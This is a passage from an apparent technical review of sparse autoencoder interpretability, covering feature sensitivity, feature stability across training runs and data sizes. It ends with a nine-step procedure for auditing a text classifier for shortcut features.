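A feature may fire on obvious examples of a pattern but not on others that fit its description equally well. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating texts, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the feature.

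The tested features came from an SAE with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that an automatic test rated as highly interpretable, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of these had 0.2 or less. Poor imitations don't seem to explain the low sensitivity. In a blind comparison, human judges found 79% of the texts that had failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from its activating texts, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it.

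Most features were fairly sensitive, but less so in wider SAEs. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. A wide SAE may have a specific algebra feature that activates on algebra texts instead of the general mathematics feature. The tests excluded rare features and many that need more than about ten tokens of context on either side. A feature for a shortcut could be rare or need that much context, so the averages may be too optimistic for an audit.

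When a feature has low sensitivity, meaning it fires on only some of the inputs that contain its pattern, ablating it understates how much the classifier relies on that pattern. Suppose the word "filename" decides the prediction in half of the requests that contain it, but its feature fires in only 60% of the requests that contain the word. Among 100 such requests, ablating the feature would change about 30 predictions instead of 50. A repair that switched off the feature would leave the other 20 predictions dependent on the word.

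### Features that differ between training runs

Training an SAE again with different random starting weights can produce different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares 96 TopK SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2. It counts a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE has a feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

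The unstable features had little influence on GPT-2's predictions. Because they also fired less often, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable features for every stable one, but switching off the stable ones still affected predictions much more. Unstable features are still worth including in an audit, because a feature with little influence on the next word may influence a label. Of their automatic descriptions, 39% mentioned a substring, such as part of a word, compared with 11% for stable features. A classifier could plausibly use a final full stop or a fragment like "27whoami" as a shortcut.

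The unstable features from different runs still covered largely the same part of the activation space, so ablating a group of related features together may be more reliable than relying on any one of them.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. When a variant of TopK was trained on 5 million tokens for Gemma-2-2B, only 2.2% of its features had a close match in the 500-million-token SAE. With 50 million tokens, 28.9% did. Standard SAEs did better, with 28.4% and 47.3%. In many of these cases, reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the features are reproducible.

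The HTTP classifier may provide too few activations. At 200 tokens per request, Marmello's 25,323 substitute requests would provide only about 5 million per layer, though web requests may need fewer because they are more uniform than general text. SQL tokens recur at several autoencoder widths, which supports the finding about the tokens but not about any single feature.

Features with similar directions may have different effects. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) matched features between SAEs trained on the same layer of an image model and ablated both members of each pair. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects on the output was at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random directions.

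The pass rates may not hold for text classifiers, and each SAE was trained on only 4,000 images, or about a million tokens at most. But the test would suit a text classifier well. If ablating a feature and its match from another run changes the same predictions in the same way, the result is less likely to be an artifact of one SAE.

### A test sequence for an SAE audit

An audit could proceed in the following order, from cheap tests that cover many patterns to expensive ones for the few that remain.

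1. Rank words, punctuation marks, text lengths and input fields by their association with each label. This avoids crediting the SAE with a fault that a simple count reveals.
2. Train at least two SAEs with different starting weights on activations from the classifier's own training data. Substitute data can leave out the shortcut altogether, and a single SAE can't show which features are reproducible.
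3. Run the classifier on the reconstructed activations and count how many predictions stay the same. If many change, the SAEs have missed something the classifier uses, and finding no suspicious features would mean little.
4. Choose features by their estimated effect on the label, at a layer and on tokens that can still influence the output. Otherwise the analyst may spend hours reading features that the classifier never uses. Set aside part of the data for the later steps, because a feature chosen for its large effect will tend to look weaker on new examples.
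5. Read weak as well as strong activations, describe the pattern, and test the feature on new texts with and without it. This catches descriptions that are too narrow and features that miss many matching inputs.
6. Ablate the feature and its match from the other SAE, and compare both with control features of equal strength and equal association with the label. Without these controls, general damage or an accident of training could pass for reliance. Ablate related features together as well, since duplicates can hide an effect.
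7. Edit the pattern out of natural texts while keeping the true label, and compare the probability shifts with those from edits of similar size that leave the pattern in place. This guards against flaws in the SAE and against the malformed inputs that token removal creates. Have a person check a sample of the edits for changed labels.
8. Collect examples from the classifier's intended setting in which the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong, and compare the error rate with that on similar examples without the pattern. Skipping this step risks removing a sound sign and making the classifier worse.
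9. After any repair, repeat the edits and the test on new data. The classifier may have switched to another token that carries the same information.
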